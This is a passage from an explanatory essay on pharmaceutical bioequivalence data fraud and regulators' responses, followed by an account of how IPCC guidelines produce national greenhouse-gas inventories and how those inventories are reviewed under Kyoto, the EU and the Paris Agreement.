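### Findings that regulators treated as isolated

That earlier case concerned Synchron Research Services, in Ahmedabad. European inspectors had found similar problems there in 2005 and 2009, but they treated them as isolated and rejected only the affected studies. The FDA inspected Synchron in November 2019, found overlapping curves in several studies, and concluded in 2021 that the company had created false data. About seventeen years after the first European findings, Citeline's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies* reported that around 100 generics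 faced suspension in Europe.

Companies that had used Synchron defended their products by citing successful inspections. EMA's committee answered that such problems are difficult or impossible to detect during an inspection, so passing one was weak evidence that the data were genuine. The committee also could not tell when the falsification had begun, so it refused to rely on any of Synchron's studies.

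GVK Biosciences, in Hyderabad, disputed that kind of reasoning in 2015. French inspectors had found manipulated electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in some of its studies. According to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*, the company had submitted one person's recording for several volunteers. The manipulation seemed to have gone on for at least five years. EMA reviewed over 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested and recommended suspending around 700, according to its *GVK Biosciences*. About 300 could stay on the market because other studies supported them.

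GVK BIO replied that the decision was highly disproportionate, because the French agency had found problems in nine studies and EMA had extended the doubt to every study at the site. The company argued that the electrocardiograms served only to check the volunteers' health and had no bearing on bioequivalence. It also quoted the French agency's view that the findings should not be extrapolated to the site's blood analysis.

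GVK was right that a false heart recording cannot change the concentration of a drug in a blood sample. EMA's argument was about the staff, because the practice was systematic, had lasted for years and had involved a number of them. If the staff at a clinic will copy one kind of record, their word that a volunteer took the right tablet is also less reliable. How much less is a matter of judgement, and EMA's decision removed hundreds of products that nobody had shown to be faulty. But rejecting only the studies in which inspectors have found fraud would give clinics little reason not to cheat, because inspectors read so few studies. After the Synchron findings of 2005 and 2009, the company lost only the studies concerned.

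### China's self-inspection order

On 22 July 2015 China's drug regulator told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data, and said that inspections would follow. CFDI's *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the regulator's inspection centre, records that companies withdrew 317 applications within about five weeks. Another 193 were exempt. BioWorld's *CFDA continues reforms, cracks down on dubious drug approval applications* reports that companies had withdrawn 1,171 by the end of June 2016. That is 82% of the applications that were not exempt.

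The inspectors had examined 68 applications by then, and the regulator had refused 30, of which 26 involved bioequivalence studies. In some of these studies, the laboratory had substituted the generic for the original drug, so the two samples were bound to match. One laboratory had dated its analyses between April and July 2010, but the factory certificate for its measuring instrument was dated March 2011. At one hospital, an employee who had joined in August 2008 had signed temperature records from January of that year. Some computer logs contained more test runs than the study reported, a sign of selective reporting. No one had challenged several of these records for five years or more.

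News reports claimed, based on the withdrawals, that 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent, which the regulator disputed. The figures do not support such a precise claim, because a company might withdraw after losing its records or because a new study cost less than defending an old one. The rules also encouraged withdrawal. In a later round, the regulator promised that it would publish the names of companies that withdrew before an inspection but would not investigate them. According to Shine's *30 new drugs rejected on falsified data*, inspectors had verified 117 applications by the end of September 2016, so the 30 refusals came to 26%. That rate covers only companies that kept their applications in place after a public warning, and the most worried companies had presumably withdrawn.

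The threat of an inspection had more effect than the inspections themselves. From March 2016 the centre published its inspection plans ten working days ahead, and companies withdrew 16 of the first 69 applications it listed. The withdrawals removed doubtful data quickly, but the centre never learned what was wrong with most of it.

### What inspections miss and how many sites they reach

Inspectors can catch falsification when it leaves evidence. At Semler Research, in Bangalore, World Health Organization inspectors found a spreadsheet on a company server with detailed instructions for manipulating samples, according to a 2016 FDA notice reproduced in Ofni Systems' *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*. Few firms leave evidence this clear. If a technician deliberately fills the wrong tube and labels it neatly, the paperwork will look perfect, because every later record describes the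 tube correctly.

Inspectors also reach few sites. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The Chinese campaign reached a larger share. The centre sent out 46 teams in nine months, and they visited 119 institutions, roughly a quarter of the at most 465 that had run the trials under review. Those visits covered only 68 of the 1,622 applications. Inspectors can cover a larger share of bioequivalence sites because there are fewer of them. In China, 82 institutions had run bioequivalence and other early trials, compared with 383 that had run later ones.

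Screening submitted data costs far less than travel and can cover every study in a regulator's files. It also led to the latest case on the FDA's list of such notices as of September 2026. In March 2025 the agency rejected all the *in vitro* studies, those done outside the body, by Raptim Research, near Mumbai. Raptim had measured how drugs pass through donated human skin, and the FDA found nearly identical results for skin donors in different studies from 2019 to 2023. The action was narrower than the one against Synapse because it did not reject Raptim's studies in people. Raptim was the sixth research firm the FDA had named over data integrity since 2011, according to FDA slides. Five of the six were Indian, and the first, Cetero Research, was in Houston.

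Screening works best against careless copying. If a laboratory diluted each copied sample by a different amount, the curves would no longer overlap. Schütz, a specialist in bioequivalence, suspects that when a guilty firm closes, its staff join other firms knowing which mistakes to avoid. The surest check is to have another laboratory repeat the study with new volunteers. Both agencies demand this once they have lost confidence in a firm, but they cannot do so every time because the repeat costs as much as the original study.

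## How the IPCC guidelines turn national statistics into an emissions figure

Governments calculate most of their greenhouse-gas emissions from statistics on fuel sales, cement output, livestock and the like, rather than measuring the gases as they leave chimneys, exhaust pipes and cattle. Statisticians have to make hundreds of choices, such as how much methane to assign to a cow, so two identical countries could report quite different totals. Nobody can repeat the year to check a total, whereas a regulator that distrusts a drug study can order a new one.

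This became a problem once governments had committed to dealing with emissions under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which they report their emissions to each other using comparable methods. The IPCC and the OECD ran a joint programme to develop those methods. According to IPCC (1996), the programme sought consensus among researchers, interest groups and national experts on the best practicable default procedures for the main gases and sources.

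The IPCC, which has 195 member countries and is best known for its assessments of climate science, has a separate task force for inventory methods. Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport (2025), in *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, write that the task force develops an agreed method and software and encourages the treaty's members to use them. The IPCC tells guideline authors to take a "cookbook approach" with step-by-step instructions, because their readers are mostly officials who have to produce an inventory. Authors also have to declare their interests, because many of the people who know the subject best compile inventories for a government or a company.

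### Which version countries must use

The IPCC revised its first guidelines in 1996 and added guidance on good practice in 2000 and 2003. The 2006 Guidelines brought this material together in five volumes. A supplement on wetlands followed in 2013, and in 2019 the IPCC adopted a Refinement that updates parts of the 2006 text without replacing it.

Countries have to use an IPCC method only once the members of the treaty decide to require it, which can be long after the IPCC publishes it. Developed countries had to switch to the 2006 Guidelines starting with the inventories due in 2015, under a decision recorded in UNFCCC (2013).

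Decision 18/CMA.1, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), extended the requirement to all members of the Paris Agreement. Under the decision, each country "shall" use the 2006 Guidelines. Countries are encouraged, but not required, to use the wetlands supplement, and any later version becomes compulsory once the members agree to it. The IPCC's adoption of the 2019 Refinement therefore did not by itself bind any country.

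The first reports under these rules were due by the end of 2024. Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet a particular rule can use a looser one.

| Subject | Standard rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others that the country's climate pledge or emissions trading covers, or that it has reported before |
| Years | Every year since 1990 | The reference year or period of the country's pledge, and every year from at least 2020 |
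| Latest year | At most two years before the report | Three years before |
| Key categories | The sources that make up 95% of emissions | At least 85% |
| Uncertainty | Figures for all sources | A discussion in words for key categories, if the data for figures are missing |
| Sources too small to estimate | Below 0.05% of the total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | Below 0.1% or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower |

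Each developing country decides whether it needs a looser rule. It has to name the rule, explain the capacity constraint and estimate when that constraint will ease, but reviewers may not question whether it lacks the capacity. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. The looser rules mainly reduce how much a country has to report and how closely it has to examine its own figures, but it still has to use the 2006 Guidelines.

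### Activity data, emission factors and tiers

Most estimates multiply two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of an activity took place, and an emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. A million tonnes of diesel contains about 43,000 terajoules of energy. The guidelines' default factor is 74.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so burning the diesel releases about 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This estimate is fairly reliable because nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide. Methane from cattle is much harder to estimate because it depends on each animal's size, feed and milk yield.

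The guidelines therefore offer methods at up to three levels of detail, called tiers. For dairy cows, Tier 1 multiplies the number of animals by a default factor for the region. If the factor were 100 kilograms of methane per cow per year (an invented figure), 2 million cows would emit 200,000 tonnes a year. In Tier 2, the country works out its own factor from data on its cows' weight, feed and milk. Tier 3 uses a detailed national model or measurements. According to the energy volume of IPCC (2006), factors based on a country's own fuels and combustion technology should reduce the uncertainty and give a better picture of trends.

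A drawback of Tier 1 for climate policy is that it misses reductions in emissions per animal. If farmers switch to a feed that cuts each cow's methane by a fifth, a Tier 1 estimate stays the same, because neither the number of cows nor the default factor has changed. The estimate falls only if the farmers keep fewer cows. A government that pays for better feed must therefore also fund better data collection if it wants the reduction to appear in its inventory.

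A default factor that is too low puts the same hidden error into the figures of everyone who uses it, as the old ozone value did.

A decision tree guides the choice of tier. In simplified form, the compiler works through these questions for each source:

1. Does the country have suitable measurements or a detailed model? If so, it uses Tier 3.
2. If not, does it have its own emission factors and sufficiently detailed activity data? If so, it uses Tier 2.
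3. If not, is the source a key category? If it is, the country should collect the data for a higher tier. Otherwise Tier 1 is enough.

A country that cannot afford the recommended method may use Tier 1 even for a key category, but it has to document why.

### Key categories

To find its key categories, a country ranks its sources by size and adds them up until they reach 95% of the total. In this invented example, the last row combines many small sources.

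| Source | Share of emissions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 45% | 45% |
| Road transport | 22% | 67% |
| Cement | 12% | 79% |
| Cattle | 8% | 87% |
| Landfills | 5% | 92% |
| Fertilised soils | 4% | 96% |
| Everything else | 4% | 100% |

Under the standard threshold, the first six sources are key categories. Lowering the threshold to 85% leaves only the first four, which saves a small inventory office a good deal of work but leaves out landfills and fertilised soils, among the hardest sources to estimate. The country also has to look for sources whose emissions have changed very differently from the total, because a small source that is growing fast can matter more than its present size suggests.

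Ranking by size alone doesn't account for the uncertainty in each figure. The guidelines include another approach that does, but the Paris rules require only the simpler one.

### How a small source dominates the uncertainty

In a hypothetical country with only two sources, power stations emit 100 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide, with an expanded uncertainty of ±5%, and cattle emit methane equivalent to 20 Mt of carbon dioxide, with an expanded uncertainty of ±40%.

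Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the guidelines, give two formulas for combining such figures. When a compiler multiplies activity data by an emission factor, the percentage uncertainties combine as

U = √(U₁² + U₂²)

If the power stations' fuel use is known to ±3% and the emission factor to ±4%, the product is known to ±5%. For the cattle, ±10% on the number of animals and ±39% on the emission factor give about ±40%, so a more accurate count of the animals would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

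To add sources together, the compiler weights each uncertainty by the size of the source:

U_total = √((U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)²) / (x₁ + x₂)

In this example, the uncertainty in the total is √((5 × 100)² + (40 × 20)²) / 120, or 7.9%. The total is therefore 120 Mt, plus or minus about 9.4 Mt.

The cattle produce one-sixth of the emissions, but their uncertainty is 8 Mt, compared with 5 Mt for the power stations. The formula adds the squares of these figures, and the cattle account for 72% of that sum. Halving the power stations' uncertainty would reduce the total uncertainty from 7.9% to 7.0%, while halving the cattle's would reduce it to 5.3%. A government that can fund only one study should therefore use it to improve the cattle estimate.

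According to Frey and colleagues, the main purpose of the uncertainty calculation is to help governments set such priorities. The IPCC's 2000 good-practice guidance cautioned that uncertainty figures were not meant to dispute an inventory's validity, and no rule sets a maximum uncertainty for a national total. If a metrology institute states too small an uncertainty, the next key comparison may expose the error. Countries, however, have no common object to measure, so a compiler's optimistic ±5% is harder to refute.

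The formulas also assume that the errors are random, fairly small and independent. If both sources were always wrong in the same direction, the uncertainty would be 13 Mt instead of 9.4 Mt. For large or lopsided uncertainties, the guidelines recommend a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws plausible values for every input thousands of times and records the spread of the totals. Frey and colleagues describe a simulation for American farmland that used 50,000 draws. It estimated that mineral soils gained 10.8 Mt of carbon each year, with a 95% range of 6.5 to 15.3 Mt.

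Neither method accounts for a source that the compiler forgot or counted twice, or for an unknown bias in a factor.

### Trends and past years

A country can know how its emissions have changed better than it knows their level. Suppose its cattle emitted 25 Mt in the base year and emit 20 Mt now, while its power stations stayed at 100 Mt. The total has fallen from 125 to 120 Mt, or 4.0%. If the true emission factor for cattle is 40% higher in both years, the total has fallen from 135 to 128 Mt, or 5.2%. If it is 40% lower, the total has fallen by 2.6%. An error of this size changes the present total by about 7%, but the trend by little more than one percentage point. This is a practical argument for setting climate targets as percentage cuts from a base year.

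The errors cancel only if the country uses the same method for every year. If a new study raises the cattle factor by 10%, the current estimate rises from 20 to 22 Mt. If the country left the base year at 25 Mt, cattle emissions would seem to have fallen by 12% instead of 20%. The Paris rules therefore require the country to recalculate the whole series, which raises the base year to 27.5 Mt and restores the 20% fall. Where old data are missing, the country can interpolate or use a related statistic.

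Recalculation solves the problem the ozone networks faced when they changed their common value, but it also means published figures are never final. A country's official emissions for 1990 can still change decades later, which changes how many tonnes it must cut to reach its target.

### Quality control inside the inventory office

The 2018 decision requires a country to have a quality-control plan and describe the checks it has made, but only encourages this for developing countries that need flexibility. Compilers should make extra checks on key categories and on any source whose method or data have changed significantly. They should also ask experts to review the inventory before submission. The treaty's own expert review comes afterwards.

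One check uses the country's fuel supply. The compiler takes the fuel produced, adds imports, subtracts exports and adjusts for changes in stocks. The carbon in the remaining fuel should roughly match the emissions calculated from what power stations, factories and drivers burned. A gap may mean that someone missed a group of users or counted fuel twice. The two results can match and still be wrong if both rely on the same faulty customs figures.

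Countries must also explain gaps in their tables with standard codes, so that readers can tell a missing estimate from a true zero. For example, "NO" means that an activity does not occur in the country, and "NE" means that the country has not estimated the activity's emissions.

### Conventions in the total

To add methane emissions to carbon dioxide emissions, a compiler needs a weight for methane. The usual weight is the *global warming potential*, which compares the warming effect of a tonne of gas over a chosen period with that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas but breaks down within about a decade, so its weight depends heavily on the period. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report puts it at 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20 years.

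The 2018 decision requires the 100-year values. In the worked example, the cattle's 20 Mt is about 0.71 Mt of methane multiplied by 28. With the 20-year weight, the same methane would count as 60 Mt, raising the national total from 120 to 160 Mt and its uncertainty from about 8% to 15%. Scientists can measure how strongly methane absorbs heat and how long it lasts, but they cannot settle the choice between 20 and 100 years by measurement.

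Any common weight makes totals comparable, but the choice of weight affects how countries compare. A country with many cattle looks better under the 100-year weight, while one that burns mostly coal looks relatively better under the 20-year weight. Countries may publish results using other measures, as long as they also report the standard one.

The guidelines use another convention for land. A growing forest absorbs carbon dioxide, and a government could claim credit for trees that would have grown without its help. Inventory compilers cannot reliably separate human influence from natural growth, so the guidelines use managed land as a proxy for human influence. A country reports all greenhouse gases emitted and absorbed on land it manages for production, conservation or other purposes, and leaves out other land.

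Each country decides which land counts as managed. If it reclassifies 10 million hectares of remote forest as managed, and each hectare absorbs a tonne of carbon dioxide a year, its reported net emissions fall by 10 Mt a year with no change in the atmosphere. Recalculating earlier years prevents a sudden drop in the series, but the reported level of emissions still depends on the definition. Global carbon models define managed land differently, and the IPCC's *Updates on the Methodology Report on Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies* (2025) lists reconciling land-use emissions among the task force's activities.

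Fuel for international flights and shipping also stays out of national totals, although countries should report it separately. No country's total includes it.

### Why countries adopted the guidelines

The guidelines save governments a lot of work. A small inventory office with national energy statistics, a livestock census and the default factors can produce a first estimate without running a laboratory. The IPCC supplies software, and organisations such as the GHG Institute teach the methods, including the error formulas above. In the 2018 decision, countries also asked the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, to pay for developing countries' reports. A country that rejected the guidelines would have to develop hundreds of factors and defend them to other countries. Countries may use national methods that better suit their circumstances if they explain them and the methods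 are consistent with the guidelines.

These benefits do not explain when countries changed versions. The 2006 Guidelines came with free defaults from the start, but, as with the ozone value, countries had little reason to switch alone. Developed countries switched as a group only nine years later, on a common date that the treaty's members had set.

It could not do much more than that, because the Paris rules describe their own system as "non-punitive". A country that departs from the guidelines mainly faces awkward questions, which are milder consequences than it would face for departing from a common unit of measurement. Countries follow the common method without being forced to, mostly because it is cheaper than the alternatives.

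Wealthy countries generally use higher tiers for their largest sources, while many developing countries still rely on Tier 1 for much of their inventory. Countries choose a tier for each source, so it is hard to give a single figure for how many use higher tiers. For example, one country may have a Tier 3 model of its forests and use Tier 1 for manure. A count by source is possible, because the Paris rules require each country to report its method for every category. But a higher tier does not guarantee a better estimate, since a national model can rest on poor data.

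### The dispute over new methods

In January 2024 the IPCC asked its task force to produce a report by the end of 2027 on how to count carbon dioxide that people remove from the air or capture from industry. The existing guidelines already cover new forests, soil carbon and some carbon storage. In July 2024 the IPCC's experts noted that the guidelines have no explicit method for direct air capture, in which machines extract the gas from ordinary air.

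Governments could not agree on the report's outline in February 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) says they had particular difficulty with removing carbon dioxide from bodies of water, for example by making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more of the gas. At the next session, in Lima in October 2025, Palau, Belgium, France, Switzerland, Austria, Germany and Antigua and Barbuda opposed a volume on the subject. They doubted that the techniques were effective, legal or harmless. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technology that experts recognised.

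The dispute was formally about accounting. A method for measuring a removal does not endorse the technology, but including the method in the guidelines gives governments an accepted way to subtract the removal from their emissions, which makes investment in the technology more attractive. Belgium said that including marine removal would have sent the wrong signal.

The compromise dropped the volume and added a meeting of experts on the disputed techniques. The decision allows additions during the next assessment cycle and keeps a chapter on carbon dioxide captured from water that inland and coastal facilities already process (IPCC, 2025). Authors may develop a method only where the science supports at least a Tier 1 approach, with default factors and obtainable data. More than 150 experts were due to attend the first authors' meeting, in Rome in April 2026, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's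 *IPCC authors begin work on CDRT-CCUS 2027 methodology report* (2026). A separate report on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate, such as soot, had gone out for expert review that February.

The longer-running dispute over the schedule mainly concerns the IPCC's next scientific assessment. Many governments want it in time for the Paris Agreement's 2028 review of global progress. Others, including India, Saudi Arabia and China, want more time and object that overlapping reviews strain small delegations, though several small island states support the faster schedule. The IPCC put off the decision again at its Bangkok session in March 2026. Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, report that the IPCC's chair expected new information on the timing of the methodology reports to inform the next round of talks, and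 that the IPCC has been spending more than it receives. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) links the budget pressure to the United States' withdrawal.

The IPCC works by consensus, so a few governments can block a new method, but the 2006 Guidelines stay in force even if governments cannot agree on additions. The treaty's members are due to review the Paris reporting rules by 2028, and they may have to do so without the new methods if those are late.

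## What expert reviewers find in national emissions reports

After a government submits its inventory, specialists from other countries review it. The UNFCCC secretariat picks them from a roster of government nominees, many of whom compile their own countries' inventories. Each team has two lead reviewers, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The reviewers work mainly from documents: the tables of emissions for every year, the statistics and factors behind them, and a written account of the methods. They send the country questions, and its staff reply with spreadsheets, studies or corrections. A team may work from home, meet in one place to review several countries, or visit the inventory office. Reviewers spent five days in Sofia in March 2026 to review Bulgaria's first report under the Paris Agreement, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert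 review of the first biennial transparency report*.

Many of the reviewers' questions come from dividing a country's reported emissions by the size of the source. Suppose a country reports 30,000 tonnes of methane from 600,000 dairy cows, or 50 kilograms per cow, while its neighbours report 110 to 130. The cows may be small and poorly fed, or the figure may be a typing error, so the reviewers ask for data on weight, feed and milk. They also look for sudden jumps between years and for sources that similar countries report but this one does not.

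Usually the country explains the figure or corrects it. If it does neither, the next step depends on the treaty.

### Adjustments under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on developed countries' emissions, starting with the years 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to another. Suppose a country with a limit of 100 Mt emits 100 Mt but reports 95. It can sell 5 Mt that it never saved. If the buyer then emits 5 Mt more, both countries appear to comply, but their combined emissions exceed their combined limits by 5 Mt. Every buyer and every honest seller therefore had a stake in the accuracy of other countries' inventories.

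If a country did not fix a problem, the reviewers could make an *adjustment*, replacing the doubtful estimate with one of their own that deliberately erred against the country. As an example with invented numbers, if a country reported 3.0 Mt from landfills and could not support the figure, the reviewers might calculate 3.5 Mt from population and default factors, multiply that by a safety factor of 1.2, and enter 4.2 Mt. For the base year, which determined how much a country could emit later, the reviewers erred toward a low figure instead.

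This gave the country a reason to produce better data, since it would lose 1.2 Mt of its allowance if it did not respond. The reviewers did not have to prove what the landfills emitted.

Problems that the reviewers could not resolve went to the protocol's Compliance Committee as "questions of implementation". The committee had a branch that gave advice and an enforcement branch that could impose sanctions. The enforcement branch had ten members, and its decisions needed a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of the rest.

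### Greece loses and regains its trading rights

Greece was the first country the enforcement branch suspended. Its problems began in the first half of 2007, when the environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from a contractor. By early 2008 the ministry had handed part of that work to a new contractor. UN reviewers examined Greece's first report under the protocol during these changes.

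According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), the expert reviewers could not tell who was responsible for what or how the old contractor had passed on its knowledge. They also could not meet the staff taking over, so they could not judge their competence. The inventory for 2005 arrived more than seven months late.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2007 | Deadline for Greece's inventory for 2005 |
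| 23 November 2007 | Greece submitted that inventory |
| 31 December 2007 | The committee received the reviewers' question |
| 4–5 March 2008 | Greece defended itself at a hearing |
| 6 March 2008 | The enforcement branch made a preliminary finding of non-compliance |
| 17 April 2008 | The branch confirmed the finding and suspended Greece |
| 7 October 2008 | The branch asked Greece to revise its repair plan |
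| 17 October 2008 | Reviewers published a favourable report after visiting the country |
| 27 October 2008 | Greece submitted a revised plan and asked for its rights back |
| 13 November 2008 | The branch restored them |

Before the hearing, the branch invited four experts, including two who had reviewed Greece. They advised that reviewers needed to visit the country and examine an inventory that its new system had produced. Greece reported progress at the hearing, and in April it pointed to its next inventory, due that month. The branch answered that one report delivered on time did not prove that the system worked. Its members had adopted the preliminary finding by consensus, but one, René Lefeber, voted against the final decision.

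The suspension barred Greece from emissions trading and from two schemes that let countries earn credits from projects abroad. Greece also had three months to submit a plan showing how it would continue its inventory work when staff or contractors changed.

The committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) lists the measures that satisfied the reviewers, which were mostly administrative. Ministry staff would work with the new contractor throughout its five-year contract and learn from the contractor, deputies would cover for staff who left, and the ministry would keep an archive of all the inventory data. The reviewers also met the relevant staff this time and confirmed that the new team had received the old contractor's data.

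The committee suspended Greece 108 days after receiving the question, and Greece took another 210 days to recover its rights. Greece had begun to reorganise before the hearing, so the case does not show how much the suspension contributed. But the suspension gave the government a reason to finish reorganising, and the branch restored Greece's rights only 17 days after Greece asked.

The reviewers questioned whether the office could keep producing reliable emissions figures for Greece. Reviewers of a metrology institute similarly look at its procedures and training as well as its measurements. The committee did not identify any Greek emissions figure as false in its decisions.

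Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* reported that the branch opened proceedings against Canada at about the same time. The branch closed that case within months, once Canada had set up its registry of emission allowances. It later suspended Croatia over the calculation of its allowance, and Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania over their inventories or the systems behind them. The sanction worked only on countries that wanted to trade under the protocol, and a country could escape the system by leaving the protocol. Canada left in 2012, when its emissions were well above its limit.

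### How much well-funded agencies still correct

The European Union runs its own review of its members' inventories, because the figures determine whether each country has met a binding annual limit on emissions from sources such as transport, buildings and farms. If a country does not correct a significant error, the reviewers can make a *technical correction*, which replaces the national figure when the EU checks compliance.

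The German research institute Oeko-Institut supplied a lead reviewer and the industry specialist for the EU's 2025 review of national inventories, according to its *Comprehensive review of Member States' greenhouse gas inventories in 2025*. The European Environment Agency reports that the EU set its national emissions limits for 2026 to 2030 after that review. The limits depend partly on recent emissions, so reviewers have to look for errors in both directions. A country gains if its figures are too high in the years used to set the limit or too low in the years when it has to comply.

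Published revisions suggest how much error remains in reports that competent agencies prepared in good faith. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) counts 41 developed and formerly communist members, including the EU, that changed their estimates for 1990 in 2026. Excluding land use, the change was below 1% for 35 members, between 1% and 2% for five, and above 2% only for the United Kingdom. Including land use, eight members' estimates changed by more than 2%. Finland's net figure for 1990 fell by 13%, or about 6.4 Mt, although its emissions outside land use hardly changed. Iceland's fell by almost as much.

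Recent figures matter more for present policy than older ones. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2023* (2025) gives 2023 emissions as governments first reported them, and the 2026 edition gives the figures for the same year after another twelve months of work. Excluding land use, 34 of the 42 totals changed by less than 1% between the two editions, and the median change was about a third of one per cent. Four changed by more than 2%, including those of Denmark, France and Romania.

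| Country | 2023 emissions as reported in 2025 (Mt) | As reported in 2026 (Mt) | Change | Cut from base year to 2023, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 39.0 | 40.6 | +4.1% | 45.2%, then 43.8% |
| France | 375.6 | 384.8 | +2.5% | 31.1%, then 29.8% |
| Germany | 672.0 | 669.6 | −0.4% | 46.3%, then 46.6% |
| Italy | 383.9 | 376.3 | −2.0% | 26.4%, then 27.5% |
| Romania | 103.9 | 95.8 | −7.8% | 66.4%, then 68.8% |
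| United Kingdom | 388.0 | 388.4 | +0.1% | 51.8%, then 50.6% |

Romania's base year is 1989, and the other countries use 1990.

Some of these errors cancel out in the total. France added 9.2 Mt and Romania and Italy together removed 15.7 Mt, but the EU's total for 2023 changed by only 0.6%. Errors in different countries do not offset each other when a binding limit applies to a single country.

Errors can also distort the trend in emissions if they affect some years more than others. Romania lowered its estimate for 2020 by almost 10% but its base-year estimate by less than 1%, so its reported cut grew. Britain's estimate for 1990 fell by 2.3% while its estimate for 2023 barely changed, so its reported cut since 1990 shrank by more than a percentage point.

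The revisions are only a rough guide to the remaining error. Some replace provisional statistics with final ones, which no reviewer could have done earlier. Others follow a new study, a reviewer's question or a mistake the staff noticed themselves, and the totals do not separate these causes. An unnoticed error produces no revision. Romania's inventories had gone through UN and EU reviews for years before revisions lowered its recent figures by 8 to 10%, so a clean review is weak evidence that a total is right to within a few per cent.

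### A gentler review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement extended regular reporting and review to nearly every country, on condition that the review would be facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive. Reviewers check whether a country has followed the 2018 reporting rules and help it identify where it needs more capacity. Transparency Partnership's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), a set of training slides, lists four review formats: a visit to the country, a central meeting of reviewers, a remote review and a simplified check.

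Reviewers write a "recommendation" when a country has broken a mandatory rule and an "encouragement" when it has not followed an optional one. The country can comment on the draft before the UNFCCC publishes the final report. The reviewers cannot replace a country's estimate with their own, as reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could, and they may not judge whether its climate pledge is ambitious enough.

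The first biennial transparency reports were due at the end of 2024. The table combines figures from the UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) and the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026).

| | 30 September 2025 | 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that had reported | 110 | 133 |
| Reviews carried out | 40 | 84 |
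| Final review reports available | 11 | 43 |

The 133 countries are 105 of the 119 that had to report and 28 of the least developed countries and small island states, which may choose when to report.

Eighteen months after the deadline, experts had still not reviewed about 49 of the submitted reports. They completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to a UN statement published by EnviroNews Nigeria, and 34 more by 10 July 2026. At the 2026 pace, they would finish the first round in about April 2027. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so dozens of governments may have to write their second report before anyone has reviewed their first. The compliance committee has stressed that reviews need enough funding, and some of the money so far has come from voluntary contributions.

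The secretariat keeps an internal database of the issues that reviewers raise, and demonstrated it to the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee in July 2026. Reviewers have had to agree on how to treat unfamiliar cases. UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* describes a meeting where 87 experts agreed on common guidance for eight issues from the 2025 and 2026 reviews. The countries' pledges, methods and technical capacity varied widely, and two teams could easily have treated the same omission differently.

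If a country's reports contain "significant and persistent" departures from the rules, the committee may discuss them with that country, but only with its consent. In July 2026 the committee's members were still working out what counts as significant or persistent. Persistence is hard to establish while most countries have submitted only one report.

### Missing reports and the United States

The Paris committee can open a case without a country's consent when a mandatory report is missing. It opened 208 cases in 2025, most of them about climate pledges that governments had not yet updated, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee writes to each government, offers advice and closes the case once the government submits the missing document.

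By July 2026, 14 countries still had not submitted everything the reporting rules required. Twelve countries that lacked a report, a pledge or both had not answered any of the committee's letters. If a report is more than a year late, the secretariat arranges for the country to join a session where other governments can question it about its progress. A country that sends no inventory under the Paris Agreement faces letters and an invitation to a meeting, a milder response than Greece received when it lost its trading rights because reviewers doubted that its inventory office would keep working.

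The letters seem to help some governments report. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 13 countries that were required to report did so, and nine of the least developed countries and island states also sent reports. The committee cannot tell how many of them would have reported without the letters.

The largest gap in reporting is from the United States, the world's second-largest emitter. As a member of the UNFCCC, it must submit an inventory by 15 April each year. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency finished its inventory, which covered emissions up to 2023, but neither published it nor sent it to the UN. Chemnick (2025), in *Enviros Release Climate Emissions Data After EPA Refused*, reports that the United States had never before failed to meet this obligation. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom-of-information request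 and posted it online that May.

The EPA did not finish an inventory in 2026 because it had abandoned the process the year before. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*, reports that the University of Maryland published its own estimate on 15 April. By 7 August the UNFCCC had received inventories from the other 42 members that report annually, but not from the United States.

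The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The government gave notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC on 27 February 2026, and its membership ends on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2026). The United States was therefore still obliged to report when both deadlines passed.

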